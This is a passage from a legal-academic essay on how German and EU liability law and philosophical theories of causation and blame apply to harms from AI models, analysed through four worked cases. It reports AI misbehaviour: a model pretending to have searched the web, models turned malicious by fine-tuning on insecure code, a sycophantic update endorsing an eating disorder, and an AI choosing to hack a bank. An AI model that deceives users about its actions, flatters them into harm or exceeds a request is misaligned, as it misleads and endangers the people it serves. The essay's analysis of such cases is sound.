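Developers may object that a harmful answer is only information. In 2021 the EU court held that a bad health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product (C-65/20). The article had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and one reader suffered a toxic reaction. The new Directive also states that information is not a product. A claimant's best answer is that the software that produced the advice is the defective product. Software is now expressly a product,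 and unlike a newspaper, this software composes new advice for each user. The courts will have to decide how far to accept this argument.

Under the bill, the 1989 Act still governs products that were on the market by 8 December 2026, even if they injure someone years later. Many chatbots in use that day will therefore stay under that Act unless a major change turns them into new products. Under the new law, the court judges a product's safety as of the day it left the manufacturer's control. The ability to send updates counts as control, so the relevant day for a hosted model will often be the day of the injury.

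### Presuming the defect or the cause

Article 10 of the Directive relieves claimants of some of the burden of proof through presumptions, each of which the developer can rebut. The German bill follows the article closely.

The court presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule that exists to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. This is the protected-purpose test written into a statute, and it means the AI Act can affect compensation even if section 823(2) does not apply. If an AI system in a medical device breaks the high-risk duties after they take effect in 2028, and a patient suffers an injury that those duties exist to prevent, the patient would not have to prove the defect. A claimant who relies on Article 55 would first have to persuade the court that it is a product-safety rule that protects individuals. Breaking the Code of Practice would not be enough, because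 the Code is voluntary.

The court also presumes a defect if the developer ignores an order to hand over relevant evidence, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury during foreseeable use. The first presumption gives a developer a strong reason to hand over its test results, but it does less to encourage testing than it might, because a developer that never ran a test has no results to withhold.

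Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the injury if such defects typically cause injuries of that kind. Whether the presumption applies can depend on how the claimant describes the defect. A user's self-harm is a typical result of a model's tendency to encourage self-harm in long conversations, but far from a typical result of unscreened computer code in the training data. Claimants should therefore describe what the model does rather than how the developer trained it.

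People who bring product liability claims can avoid much of the difficulty of tracing a model's tendency to its source, because they have to link the defect to the injury but don't have to link a particular dataset to the defect. A user injured by malicious medical advice, for example, doesn't need to know whether training on flawed code or on other data made the model malicious.

Even after the developer has disclosed its evidence, a claimant may still find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, especially because the technology is complex. The claimant then only has to show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely. The Directive's recitals give the example of a claimant who could prove the causal link only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system.

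This could change the result in the earlier example, in which flawed data caused about 95% of a model's malicious answers. Wright and Puppe would not accept that figure alone as proof of what caused one particular answer. Under the new rule, a court could accept it as showing that the link was likely, and the developer would then have to prove that this answer was one of the other 5%.

Under the bill, the developer also cannot reduce its payment to the victim by arguing that someone else contributed to the harm. If a defective model and a careless hospital together injure a patient, the developer owes the patient the full amount and can then try to recover a share from the hospital.

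## How philosophers' accounts compare with the two legal tests

German lawyers use the adequacy test and the protected-purpose test to narrow the long list of factual causes. Philosophers and computer scientists have a similar problem, because their basic definitions of causation count almost every choice a developer made as a cause. To narrow the list, some build expectations into the definition. Others rank the causes, so that one choice can be more of a cause than another.

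### Normality

Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, conclude that causation must depend on something besides the equations that describe how events depend on one another. In one example, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a man's coffee. A bodyguard, who doesn't know this, adds an antidote, and the man lives. The equations for this story are the same as those for a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have started. Most people call both the lightning and the match causes of the fire, but few would say that the antidote saved the man.

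They add a ranking of possible situations from more to less normal. To show that something was a cause, we must imagine changing it, and perhaps other facts too, so that the outcome disappears. Under their rule, the imagined situation must be at least as normal as the real one. The antidote fails this requirement because it matters only if someone poisons the coffee. "Normal" covers both what usually happens and what ought to happen according to morality, the law, a company's policy or the proper working of a machine.

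The ranking also orders the remaining causes. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013) applies it to a story in which a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a desk, leaving none when one is needed. Only assistants are allowed to take the pens. The professor's action is the better cause, because it would have been more normal for the professor to obey the rule than for the assistant not to take a pen.

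The accounting firm would have kept its £18,000 if the developer had rewarded only useful look-ups, or if the firm had set a lower spending limit. If customers normally leave the limit at its default, and careful developers check their rewards, the reward counts as a cause and the limit does not. A contract that required customers to set a limit would change this. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) gives a similar example about seat belts. If a belt below the legal standard breaks in a crash, people can call it a cause of the death. If a belt that meets the standard breaks under extreme force, they blame the circumstances.

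Normality depends on how unusual or improper an act was, while adequacy depends on how much the act raised the chance of the harm, so normality can't substitute for adequacy. Von Kries's coachman took the wrong road, and lightning struck his passenger. Taking the right road would have been more normal, and the lightning would have missed the passenger. The coachman's mistake therefore counts as a cause on Halpern and Hitchcock's account, although it fails the adequacy test.

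One objection is that whoever chooses the ranking can exclude an unwelcome cause. Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the equations are objective once the variables are settled, and that people can criticise a choice of norms on rational grounds. A lawyer who relied on a norm would have to argue for it. That is a fair answer for a courtroom, but it turns much of the dispute about causation into a dispute about what developers ought to do.

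### Robustness

The philosopher James Woodward asks whether the link between an act and its effect would survive changes in the background conditions. In *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (2006), he discusses David Lewis's example of a letter of recommendation that wins one candidate a job. A rival therefore takes a job elsewhere, marries someone there and has descendants, who eventually die. Those deaths would not have happened without the letter, but almost any small change along the way would have broken the link. Shooting someone through the heart at close range, by contrast, kills in nearly all conditions. People are much more willing to say that the shot caused a death than that the letter did.

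Training experiments can measure something similar. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the link between insecure code and misalignment was fragile across models and random seeds, while the link between reckless medical advice and misalignment was much more robust.

Robustness is closely related to adequacy. In the earlier invented example, the chance of loss is 30% with the careless reward and 6% with the better one. Across 100 equally likely sets of background conditions, the loss therefore occurs in 30 with the careless reward and in 6 with the better one. If the careless reward never prevents a loss that would occur with the better one, those 6 are among the 30, and the loss depends on the reward in the other 24. The share of conditions in which the link holds is then equal to the difference between the two probabilities.

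But someone has to decide which conditions may vary. In the example of the taxi driver who made a passenger miss her train, the link between the delay and her injury is robust if we hold the next train's cracked axle fixed, and fragile if we don't. Woodward sets aside changes that are too far-fetched, but this doesn't settle whether to hold a hidden crack fixed. Traeger's formula settles it through the optimal observer.

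### Degrees of responsibility and blame

In 2004 Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a number for how far an act is responsible for an outcome. If the act was not a cause, the number is 0. Otherwise,

responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other facts that we would have to change before the outcome depended on the act. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six voters has responsibility 1, because any one of them could have changed the result. If she wins by 11 to 0, five others would have to switch before one vote mattered, so each voter has responsibility 1/6. When either of two flawed datasets was enough to make a model malicious, each has responsibility 1/2. When the model needed both, each has responsibility 1.

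This number takes all the facts as known. Blame allows for uncertainty by averaging responsibility over every situation *s* that the person thought possible before acting:

blame = Σ Pr(*s*) × responsibility in *s*

Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but all ten marksmen have a degree of blame of 1/10.

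Blame is formally similar to adequacy. When nothing else could have produced the harm, responsibility is 1 in cases where the harm depends on the act and 0 in the rest, so blame is the probability that the harm will depend on the act. If other causes might have produced the harm, blame can be higher, because the formula assigns partial responsibility to an act that was one of several sufficient causes. For the careless reward, the harm depends on the reward in 24 cases out of 100. If the reward was one of two sufficient causes in the 6 cases where the loss would have happened anyway, each of those cases adds 1/2, and blame is (24 + 6 × 1/2)/100, or 27%.

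Blame differs from adequacy mainly in whose probabilities go into the sum. In its basic form, blame uses the beliefs of the person who acted. Chockler and Halpern note that a court may instead use what that person should have believed. In their example, a doctor gives a patient with high blood pressure a drug that kills him. If the doctor did not know of the danger, his blame is 0 under his own beliefs, but high if the court uses what he would have believed had he read the medical literature and checked the patient's blood pressure. They add that various legal theories have also used what the person believed after the event.

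Traeger's formula matches none of these, but their framework can express it. The framework separates uncertainty about the facts of the case, such as the patient's blood pressure, from uncertainty about how the world works, such as the drug's side effects. A judge applying the adequacy test would base the first on Traeger's list of circumstances and the second on the science available at trial.

### An example in which blame and adequacy disagree

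In the earlier invented example, code with hidden security holes raised the chance of malicious financial advice from 1% to 40%. Suppose that, when training the model, the developer thought there was only a 1 in 400 chance that the code would have any such effect. To keep the calculation simple, we ignore cases where the model would have given such advice anyway.

| Whose view | Chance that the effect is real | Rise in the chance of harm if it is | Blame |
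|---|---|---|---|
| The developer at training | 1/400 | 0.39 | about 0.001 |
| The adequacy test | 1 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Judged by its own beliefs, the developer has almost no blame, but its choice is an adequate cause. If a developer instead uses a harmless dataset that it wrongly believes to be dangerous, it has a high degree of blame by its own beliefs, but its choice is not an adequate cause.

### Costs, alternatives and Beckers's definition

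Writing with Max Kleiman-Weiner, Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, proposed a measure that is closer still to adequacy. It starts with the probability of the outcome given the act and subtracts the probability given an alternative, counting a negative result as 0. It then reduces the answer if the alternative would have cost more:

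blameworthiness = (difference in probability) × (N − extra cost)/N

N must be larger than the cost of any alternative, and a larger N gives cost less weight. The final figure is the highest that any alternative produces.

Suppose a better reward would have cost the developer an extra £1 million, and N is £10 million. The developer's blameworthiness for not using it is then 0.24 × 9/10, or 0.216. Not releasing the model would have removed the whole 30% risk, but if that would have cost £9 million, the developer's blameworthiness for releasing it is only 0.30 × 1/10, or 0.03. Negligence law leads to a similar result because it does not count non-release as a precaution. The adequacy test leaves cost out, because whether a precaution was worth its price is a question of fault.

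Measures based on probability have trouble with harms that would probably have happened anyway. If every member of a firing squad is sure that the others will shoot, no one's shot changes the probability of death, so by these measures nobody is blameworthy. AI developers could make the same excuse if each were sure that its customers would otherwise use a rival's equally dangerous model. The comparison in the adequacy test has this weakness too, but the older negative wording, which excludes only freak accidents, does not.

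Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, deals with the firing squad by combining a causal condition with an epistemic one, meaning a condition about belief. A person, or an AI system, is responsible for an outcome if both hold:

1. The act caused the outcome, under his counterfactual version of the NESS test.
2. The agent believed that some alternative would have made the outcome less likely. It is also enough if the agent believed that an alternative would have left the outcome equally likely but made it less likely that the agent's own act would cause it.

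The second part of the belief condition applies to each marksman, who could have chosen not to fire. It would also apply to the developer who points to its rivals.

Beckers gives priority to the probability of the outcome. In one of his examples, a man thinks there is a 60% chance that his partner will set off a bomb. He flips a switch that makes the explosion certain. Because of the way the detonators are wired, this lowers the chance that his own act will be the cause from 60% to 40%. He is still responsible, since he made the explosion more likely.

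The definition has no equivalent of "appreciably". A developer that saw a 1 in 400 chance of a dangerous effect meets the belief condition, because it believed that other data would have been slightly safer. Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility, which adds the rise in the probability of the outcome to a weighted rise in the probability of causing it. For this developer, the rise in the probability of the outcome is only about 0.001. A developer that had never thought of the danger would not be responsible at all, so the definition rewards ignorance unless a court substitutes what the developer should have believed.

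Beckers wrote the definition so that it could apply to an AI system itself. He treats any action that results from the correct operation of the system's program as under the system's control. Calling a model responsible in this sense doesn't reduce the developer's responsibility, because several agents can meet the conditions for the same outcome.

### Hart and Honoré against Moore

Philosophers of law also disagree about whether limits on responsibility belong to causation. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in *Causation in the Law* (1959), argued that many of them do. They thought that ordinary people distinguish causes from mere conditions, and that judges mostly follow the same principles. If someone drops a lit cigarette in dry bracken and another person deliberately pours petrol on the dying flames, ordinary people would say that the second person burned down the forest. A coincidence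 can also break the causal connection, as when a man knocks someone down and a falling tree happens to kill the victim where he lies.

On this view, a criminal who uses a model to rob a firm caused the robbery, and the developer at most gave him an opportunity. Hart and Honoré accepted that people can be liable for providing an opportunity, but distinguished this from causing harm. Their principle about deliberate acts is a weaker defence for the developer if an AI agent breaks into a bank unasked, because the principle concerns free and informed human choices.

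In *Causation and Responsibility* (2009), Michael Moore argues instead that causation is a natural relation that comes in degrees. In his view, an act's contribution shrinks as the chain of events grows longer and other causes join it, and responsibility ends when the contribution becomes too small. He therefore rejects foreseeability as a test of causation. He objects that any harm has many true descriptions, some foreseeable and some not, and that the test doesn't determine which to use. He also considers the test redundant, because a court that has found someone careless has already considered what they could foresee.

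Moore criticises the harm-within-the-risk test, the American version of the protected-purpose test, for a related reason. He thinks it measures how well the harm matches what made the conduct blameworthy, which concerns fault rather than how much the conduct caused. German judges could accept much of this, since they don't regard adequacy as a true test of causation either. Moore's objection is stronger against courts that say these tests identify causes.

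Moore's own view poses a problem for claims against AI developers. According to Halpern and Hitchcock, Moore holds that causes are events, so if a neighbour fails to water the flowers in a drought, the drought kills them and the neighbour's failure does not. By the same reasoning, training a model on flawed data can cause harm, but skipping a safety test can't. Moore allows responsibility for omissions on a separate ground, that acting would have prevented the harm. Many complaints about AI developers concern missing tests or warnings, so they would depend on that ground. Moore also doesn't provide a unit for measuring causal contribution, which a judge would need to say when a long chain from training to injury has become too weak.

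### How ordinary people divide causation

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) tested how people in Britain and the United States judge such cases. Participants read about an AI system that hacked hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank, then rated each party from 0 to 100 for causality, blame and foreseeability.

In the first study, a user asked the system only to "generate money quickly", and the system chose to hack the bank. The 50 participants rated the system's causality at 80 on average and the user's at 42. A second study, with about 160 people, varied whether the user or the system chose the means and the goal. The user scored 82 and the system 62 when the user ordered the hacking, but the system scored 80 and the user 51 when the system chose the means. Letting the system also choose the goal, out of a newly developed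 desire for influence, made no significant difference.

Another study, with 159 participants in the final sample, also included the developer. In the misuse version, a malicious user ordered the hacking. The developer had found in testing that the system could suggest attacks on banks, but had released it to beat competitors. In the misalignment version, the user made the vague request and went shopping, and the developer had not done enough security testing. The average ratings were as follows.

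| Rating | Misuse: user | Misuse: AI | Misuse: developer | Misalignment: user | Misalignment: AI | Misalignment: developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causality | 86 | 54 | 78 | 38 | 73 | 82 |
| Blame | 88 | 49 | 78 | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| Foreseeability | 71 | 53 | 81 | 25 | 61 | 62 |

Participants gave the developer a high causality score in both versions. It did not differ significantly from the malicious user's score in the first version or the system's in the second. The malicious user, who deliberately ordered a crime, scored highest, which partly supports Hart and Honoré. But participants did not treat his choice as ending the developer's part in the harm. Nor did they leave a responsibility gap when the system chose the crime itself. Mentioning the developer lowered the innocent user's causality score from 51 to 38 and left the system's score much the same.

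The study can't show how people judge a careful developer, because the developer had done something wrong in both versions. In the misalignment version, experts said that proper testing could have anticipated the failure. Participants also knew that the hacking had happened, so hindsight may have raised their foreseeability ratings.

These ratings are evidence about what jurors may find natural, but they are not a standard for correct judgments, because they change with details that should not matter. When Carro and Lagnado described the same AI system as a language model plus a tool that carried out its plans, the user's causality score in the vague-request case fell from 51 to 25, even though he had done the same thing. When they reversed the roles, so that an AI made the vague request and a person chose to hack the bank, the person scored 93, against 80 for an AI that made the same choice.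 Participants also gave the AI a good deal of blame, which doesn't help a court decide who should pay. Carro and Lagnado call their work descriptive, not normative.

### Variables, degrees and purposes

Formal accounts can reveal the source of a disagreement between lawyers. Wright and Puppe, for example, disagree about whether a small supplier of flawed data is a cause when a larger supplier's data was enough by itself. Halpern's 2014 paper discusses a vote with the same structure, in which one voter controls eight votes and another three. If the first voter must cast all eight together, only that voter caused the victory. If the eight votes can be split, the second voter is also a cause, with responsibility 1/2. A court could therefore ask whether the larger supplier could realistically have provided only part of its data, instead of arguing about how to describe the full amount.

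Graded answers can also show a court how close a case is, but degrees of responsibility are not shares of the damages, because they don't always add up to 1. Two companies whose datasets were both needed each have responsibility 1, for a total of 2. If a court divides each company's figure by the total, each pays half, which is also the result when either dataset alone was enough. The formulas also don't set a threshold, so a judge still has to decide whether a figure such as 0.001 or 0.39 is appreciable.

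None of these accounts can supply a rule's purpose. In the English case about the drowned sheep, a ship with pens would have been more normal than one without, so the missing pens count as a cause on Halpern and Hitchcock's account. Their absence also made it much more likely that a storm would wash the sheep away. Neither point explains why the owner lost. Someone could add a variable for disease or rank the situations differently, but only after learning from the Act what the pens were for.

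## Four cases judged step by step

These four cases combine real behaviours with invented victims. Each analysis covers cause, description, adequacy, knowledge and protected purpose, then gives a verdict and the fact that would change it. We assume that a German court hears every case and applies the general experience of December 2026. The words "assume" and "suppose" mark the other invented facts.

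### Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1

GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it were searching. Suppose a shop owner asks it to look up the day's exchange rate and convert a supplier's invoice. The model multiplies by an old rate from its training data and gives the impression that it found the rate online, so she prices her stock too low and loses £6,000.

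Williams and colleagues don't identify the training choice behind the habit. If OpenAI rewarded use of the browser without checking what the model used it for, the reward was a factual cause of the pretence. The shop owner also has to connect the pretence to her loss, because a model that openly used a remembered rate would have given her the same wrong figure. If she would have checked a figure she knew was remembered, the false impression of a search was a factual cause of her loss.

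The behaviour to judge is passing off something else as the result of a search. This description fits the missing precaution, which was to read some of the responses in which the model used the browser and check whether it had really searched. A developer has a reason to do that, because a model that earns points for using a tool may learn to use it just to earn them. "Calculator hacking" is too narrow a description, since no earlier model was known for it, and "reward hacking" is too broad, since it also covers a model that cheats on a coding test.

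Adequacy is easy to show on that description. An optimal observer could recognise the reward rule when training began and the habit by release. Two later models showed the habit, GPT-5.2 in 11 cases per 100,000 responses and GPT-5.4 in 35. If it was as common here, the observer would need about 27,000 random responses at the lower rate, or 8,500 at the higher one, to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An automated grader can read that many, and far fewer would be enough if the sample included only responses that used the browser.

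It is less clear what a careful developer would have found in November 2025. Williams and colleagues believe that auditing a simulated deployment would have exposed the habit, but members of the team did not publish an early account of that approach until December. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* said the company had "now started using" it. OpenAI was therefore probably not careless in releasing GPT-5.1 without such an audit. But reading a sample of browser responses required no new method, and reward hacking was already a familiar problem, so the shop owner still has a good argument that OpenAI was careless. Her argument would be stronger if GPT-5.4 had misled her, because by then the company had identified and named the habit.

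Her main difficulty is the protected-purpose test. Her loss was purely financial, and section 823(1) of the Civil Code does not protect against such losses. The EU's duties on systemic risk concern much larger harms. A contract could help her. If she pays a provider that promises to search the web, the promise is meant to let her rely on the results.

The loss is therefore attributable to OpenAI under a contract of that kind, but not under general tort law. Section 823(1) would apply if someone had been physically harmed, for example if a parent had asked the model to look up a medicine's current dose and a child had fallen ill because the model only pretended to search.

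### Flawed fine-tuning data at three dates

Suppose a software company uses a developer's online service to fine-tune a model on the company's own examples. The examples contain code with hidden security holes, which a competent reviewer would have found. The company sells the fine-tuned model as a coding assistant. A user asks it an ordinary health question, gets a malicious answer, follows it and ends up in hospital.

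The company supplied the data, and the developer supplied the model and the service. The tendency needed both contributions, so each is a cause under all the definitions. A copy of the same model tuned on secure code would show what the data contributed. The developer can't argue that any model would have reacted the same way. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that Betley and co-authors found the strongest effects in only two models, GPT-4o and one from the Qwen family.

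The right description is broad misbehaviour after fine-tuning on data that conceals harm. The obvious precaution is to ask the finished model a few dozen questions unrelated to code. "Malicious health advice" would be too narrow a description, because the reason for asking those questions applies to any subject.

Adequacy hardly depends on the date, since the judge uses the experience of December 2026 even for an act in January 2025. It depends much more on which model the company chose. Domingues and colleagues found that the two newest of the eight models they tested were the least susceptible, although newer models were not consistently safer. A company that tunes a resistant new model in December 2026 may therefore raise the danger less than one that tuned an older model in January 2025, even though it has had far more warning. In this case the model is assumed to be susceptible at every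 date, so the company's data is an adequate cause. The developer's decision to run the service without checking how tuned models behave is also an adequate cause, assuming that such a check would have caught most of those that misbehave.

What each of them should have known does depend on the date.

**January 2025.** Betley and co-authors had not yet published, but researchers knew that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safety training. In a 2024 paper, Xiangyu Qi and co-authors had shown that fine-tuning on even harmless data could make a model more willing to comply with harmful requests. But that danger requires somebody to make a harmful request, and this user asked an innocent question. The company was careless about the security holes, but neither it nor the developer was careless about malicious health advice.

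**Late 2025.** The discovery had been public since February and concerned a model that customers could fine-tune through a commercial service. In June, OpenAI researchers published their own study of the effect. By late 2025, a developer selling such a service should have warned its customers or checked the tuned models. A small software company had much less reason to follow alignment research. If the service's instructions didn't mention the effect, as this case assumes, the company was probably not at fault for failing to test its assistant on health questions.

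**December 2026.** The developer and the customer both have specific advice to follow. Schreiber and Goldstein recommended in May that customers test a model's alignment at several points during fine-tuning, and that services give them the access to do so. A customer without that access can lower the learning rate, which controls how far each example changes the model. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, this removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the model's performance on the task. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could be used to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. If the weights are secret, only the developer can measure that activity.

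*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that stopping training early removed the tendency in one of Schreiber and Goldstein's models but only suppressed its expression in another. A customer that stopped early, asked a reasonable range of questions and got normal answers would have broken no duty, even if the tendency surfaced later.

The protected-purpose test gives different results as the duties change. In January 2025, the only duty anyone broke was the company's duty to screen its code, which was not meant to prevent harms like the user's illness. The later duty to check how a tuned model behaves is meant to prevent such harms, because it exists to address the broad effects that narrow data can have. The developer can't avoid this duty by blaming the company's choice of data, since the duty exists because of what customers' data might do to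 the model.

Under negligence law, the injury is attributable to nobody in January 2025, to the developer in late 2025, and to both in December 2026. The first verdict could change if the developer's own staff had seen a tuned model turn malicious in a private experiment in 2024, because the company could not then rely on the effect being unpublished.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reported that the updated model not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, which it wrote. Suppose that on 26 April someone who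 has an eating disorder gets a similar answer, eats even less because of it and needs hospital treatment.

The update combined several changes, including new ways of using customer feedback, the model's memory of earlier chats and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately, but together they may have made the model more sycophantic by weakening the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. If the behaviour required all the changes, each one is a but-for cause, and testing them separately could not have revealed the behaviour.

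The patient doesn't have to separate the changes, because she can complain about the release of the combined update. OpenAI had restored the previous version by about 29 April, so an expert with access to both versions could send each the same message a few hundred times and count the dangerous replies. This test wouldn't show whether the patient would have eaten less anyway, so the case assumes she did so because of the answer.

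"Flattery" is too broad a description, since most flattery hurts nobody, and "praising hunger" is too narrow. A test for sycophancy would check whether the model endorses what users say or plan even when it is false or harmful. Before the accident, OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy.

Suppose that, in the comparison, the old version wrote such affirmations in 2% of attempts and the new one in 30%, which is a large increase. OpenAI knew about the new reward, and anyone testing the finished model could have recognised its tendency to write them, so the release is an adequate cause.

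OpenAI also had plenty of warning from published research. In 2022, Ethan Perez and co-authors reported that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back, and that training on human preferences did not remove this tendency. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and co-authors found sycophancy in five leading assistants and showed that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, which explains how rewarding approval can produce the behaviour. The closest warning came in November 2024, when Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and co-authors trained models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate users for better ratings. When only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify them and behave normally with the rest.

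People at OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but the release process included no test for it, and OpenAI didn't ask its expert testers to look for it. Some testers still said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it because the automated tests generally looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it.

That last piece of evidence is much weaker than it looks. People tend to like a model that has learned to please them, so good user ratings can't show that it isn't sycophantic. OpenAI came close to saying this when it admitted in its first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

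In the later review, OpenAI described the launch as "the wrong call". A judge should give that admission little weight as proof of carelessness, because the company made it after seeing the result. The testers commented before the launch, but some were more concerned about changes in tone and style than about sycophancy. The best evidence of carelessness is that OpenAI added a reward for users' approval, which researchers had linked to sycophancy, and released the model without testing for sycophancy.

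OpenAI could argue that a duty to test for sycophancy is meant to protect the quality of answers, not people's health. It could add that deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus, as it wrote in the review. But it already tested how its models answered questions about suicide and health, so it knew that people asked them. Agreeing with a sick person's harmful plan is one of the clearest dangers of a model that agrees too readily. OpenAI might also say that it would have released the model whatever a sycophancy test had found, since it had overruled its testers. That does not excuse the missing test, and a poor score would have been harder to dismiss than the testers' feeling about the model.

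The injury is attributable to OpenAI, and the victim's case is the strongest of the four. The verdict would change if the restored version wrote the same affirmations just as often, because then the update would not have raised the danger, though OpenAI might still have been careless.

### The hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish its weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The model scored 81% on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained with that material scored 90.5%, and the model's predecessor, K3, scored 33.3%. The weights became public on 4 November. Suppose that a criminal downloads them, uses the model to break into a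 clinic's network and destroys its patient records.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) says that nobody at Moonshot set out to build a hacking tool. The model's hacking ability rose steadily as the company trained it further after the initial stage. Moonshot traced the rise to security content in its general data and to security tasks among its reinforcement-learning exercises. The tasks make the ability less surprising than the general data does, because a model that practises security tasks can be expected to get better at them.

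The clinic has to show that publishing the weights contributed to the break-in. Moonshot can reply that the criminal could have used V4.1-Flash instead, an open model from its rival DeepSeek that, by Moonshot's own count, scored 85.7% on the same test. As with the dataset held in reserve, the release may fail the but-for test, but it is a cause under both NESS and the modified Halpern-Pearl definition.

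The description, "helping someone break into computer networks", leaves little to dispute. Moonshot had measured that ability, and governments had measured it in K3.

Adequacy is harder to assess and depends on what the judge compares the release with. The figures below use the scores to show what each model could do against several targets, assuming the targets are equally difficult and success against one doesn't affect the others.

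| Model | One task | At least one of three | All of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| K3 | 33.3% | 70% | 0.4% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% | 99% | 35% |
| V4.1-Flash (DeepSeek) | 85.7% | 99.7% | 46% |
| K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% | 99.9% | 61% |

Removing the data would make almost no difference to a criminal who can choose among several targets and needs only one success, but a large difference to one whose crime requires five successes in a row.

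But the last row is the wrong comparison for adequacy. Moonshot never published the more dangerous version, so the precaution did not lower a risk that anyone outside the company faced. The judge should compare the world before and after the release. The release would plainly have raised the danger if K3 had been the best open model, but it may have raised it very little because V4.1-Flash was already available. The negative wording of the adequacy test avoids this difficulty, because a break-in aided by a capable hacking model is not a freak accident.

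The judge could also leave rival models out of the comparison if publishing them was wrongful in the same way. The judge would then have to decide whether DeepSeek had acted wrongfully, even though DeepSeek is not a party to the lawsuit.

Moonshot's knowledge is the easiest part of the case. In July, three months before the announcement, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Even so, the institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access (quoted in TechInformed, *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes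 simulated network attack*). Moonshot then ran its own test on the new model and measured a much higher score.

The data removal therefore shows that Moonshot foresaw the danger. A company that measures a danger and tries to reduce it can't later call it unforeseeable. This reasoning puts Moonshot at little disadvantage for being careful and open, because a careful developer would have tested the successor anyway once the institutes had published their assessment of K3.

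The removal helps Moonshot on fault because it is evidence of care, but it doesn't settle how much care the law required. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, quotes the company's aim of not releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, for example by letting more organisations inspect old software. Maier calls the argument serious, but notes that its key comparison is with closed models. The developer of a closed model can monitor and block its users, whereas nobody can recall downloaded weights. An open model that is slightly less capable than its closed rivals may therefore be more dangerous. The standard also loosens as the leading closed models improve, because a company can then publish more hacking ability while staying behind them.

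The clinic still has to name a reasonable precaution that Moonshot failed to take. Withholding the model altogether doesn't count, but Moonshot could have delayed publishing the weights. From the announcement until 4 November, it offered the model only through its own apps and online service, and it could have continued to do so for a few months while software makers repaired the flaws that such models can find. The clinic would have to show that this delay would probably have prevented the break-in.

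If Moonshot had a duty to limit the model's hacking ability before publishing the weights, the break-in is the kind of harm that duty was meant to prevent, so it can still be attributed to Moonshot even though a criminal chose to commit it. A partly successful precaution doesn't weaken that conclusion. It may have protected systems that only the 90.5% version could have entered, but it didn't protect a clinic whose system the released version could enter.

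The break-in is attributable to Moonshot if publishing the weights at that level was careless, but the present evidence isn't enough to tell whether it was. The existence of V4.1-Flash matters most, because if the next-best open model had scored 40%, the release would have greatly raised the danger and been much harder for Moonshot to defend as a modest step.

### Where the two tests disagree

None of these harms was a freak accident, so the adequacy test excludes very little. It is difficult to apply only in the Kimi case, where another model could have done the same damage. The protected-purpose test excludes more, either because the victim lost only money or because the breached duty concerned a different danger.

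| Case | Adequate cause? | Within the protected purpose? | Why the tests disagree | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking, lost money | Yes | Only under a contract | The reward made such losses more likely, but section 823(1) does not protect money | Attributable to OpenAI in contract only |
| Flawed data, January 2025: company | Yes | No | Screening code protects against break-ins, not illness | Not attributable in negligence |
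| Flawed data, January 2025: developer | Yes | No | The danger was real, but nobody yet had a duty to look for it | Not attributable in negligence |
| Flawed data, late 2025: company | Yes | No | The company had still broken only its duty to screen code | Probably not attributable |
| Flawed data, late 2025: developer | Yes | Yes | They agree | Attributable |
| Flawed data, December 2026: both | Yes, if the model is susceptible | Yes | They agree | Attributable to both |
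| GPT-4o update, physical injury | Yes | Yes | They agree | Attributable to OpenAI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, destroyed records | Doubtful | Yes, if there was a duty to limit hacking ability | Break-ins are the danger the duty addresses, but a rival model was just as capable | Attributable to Moonshot only if the release was careless |
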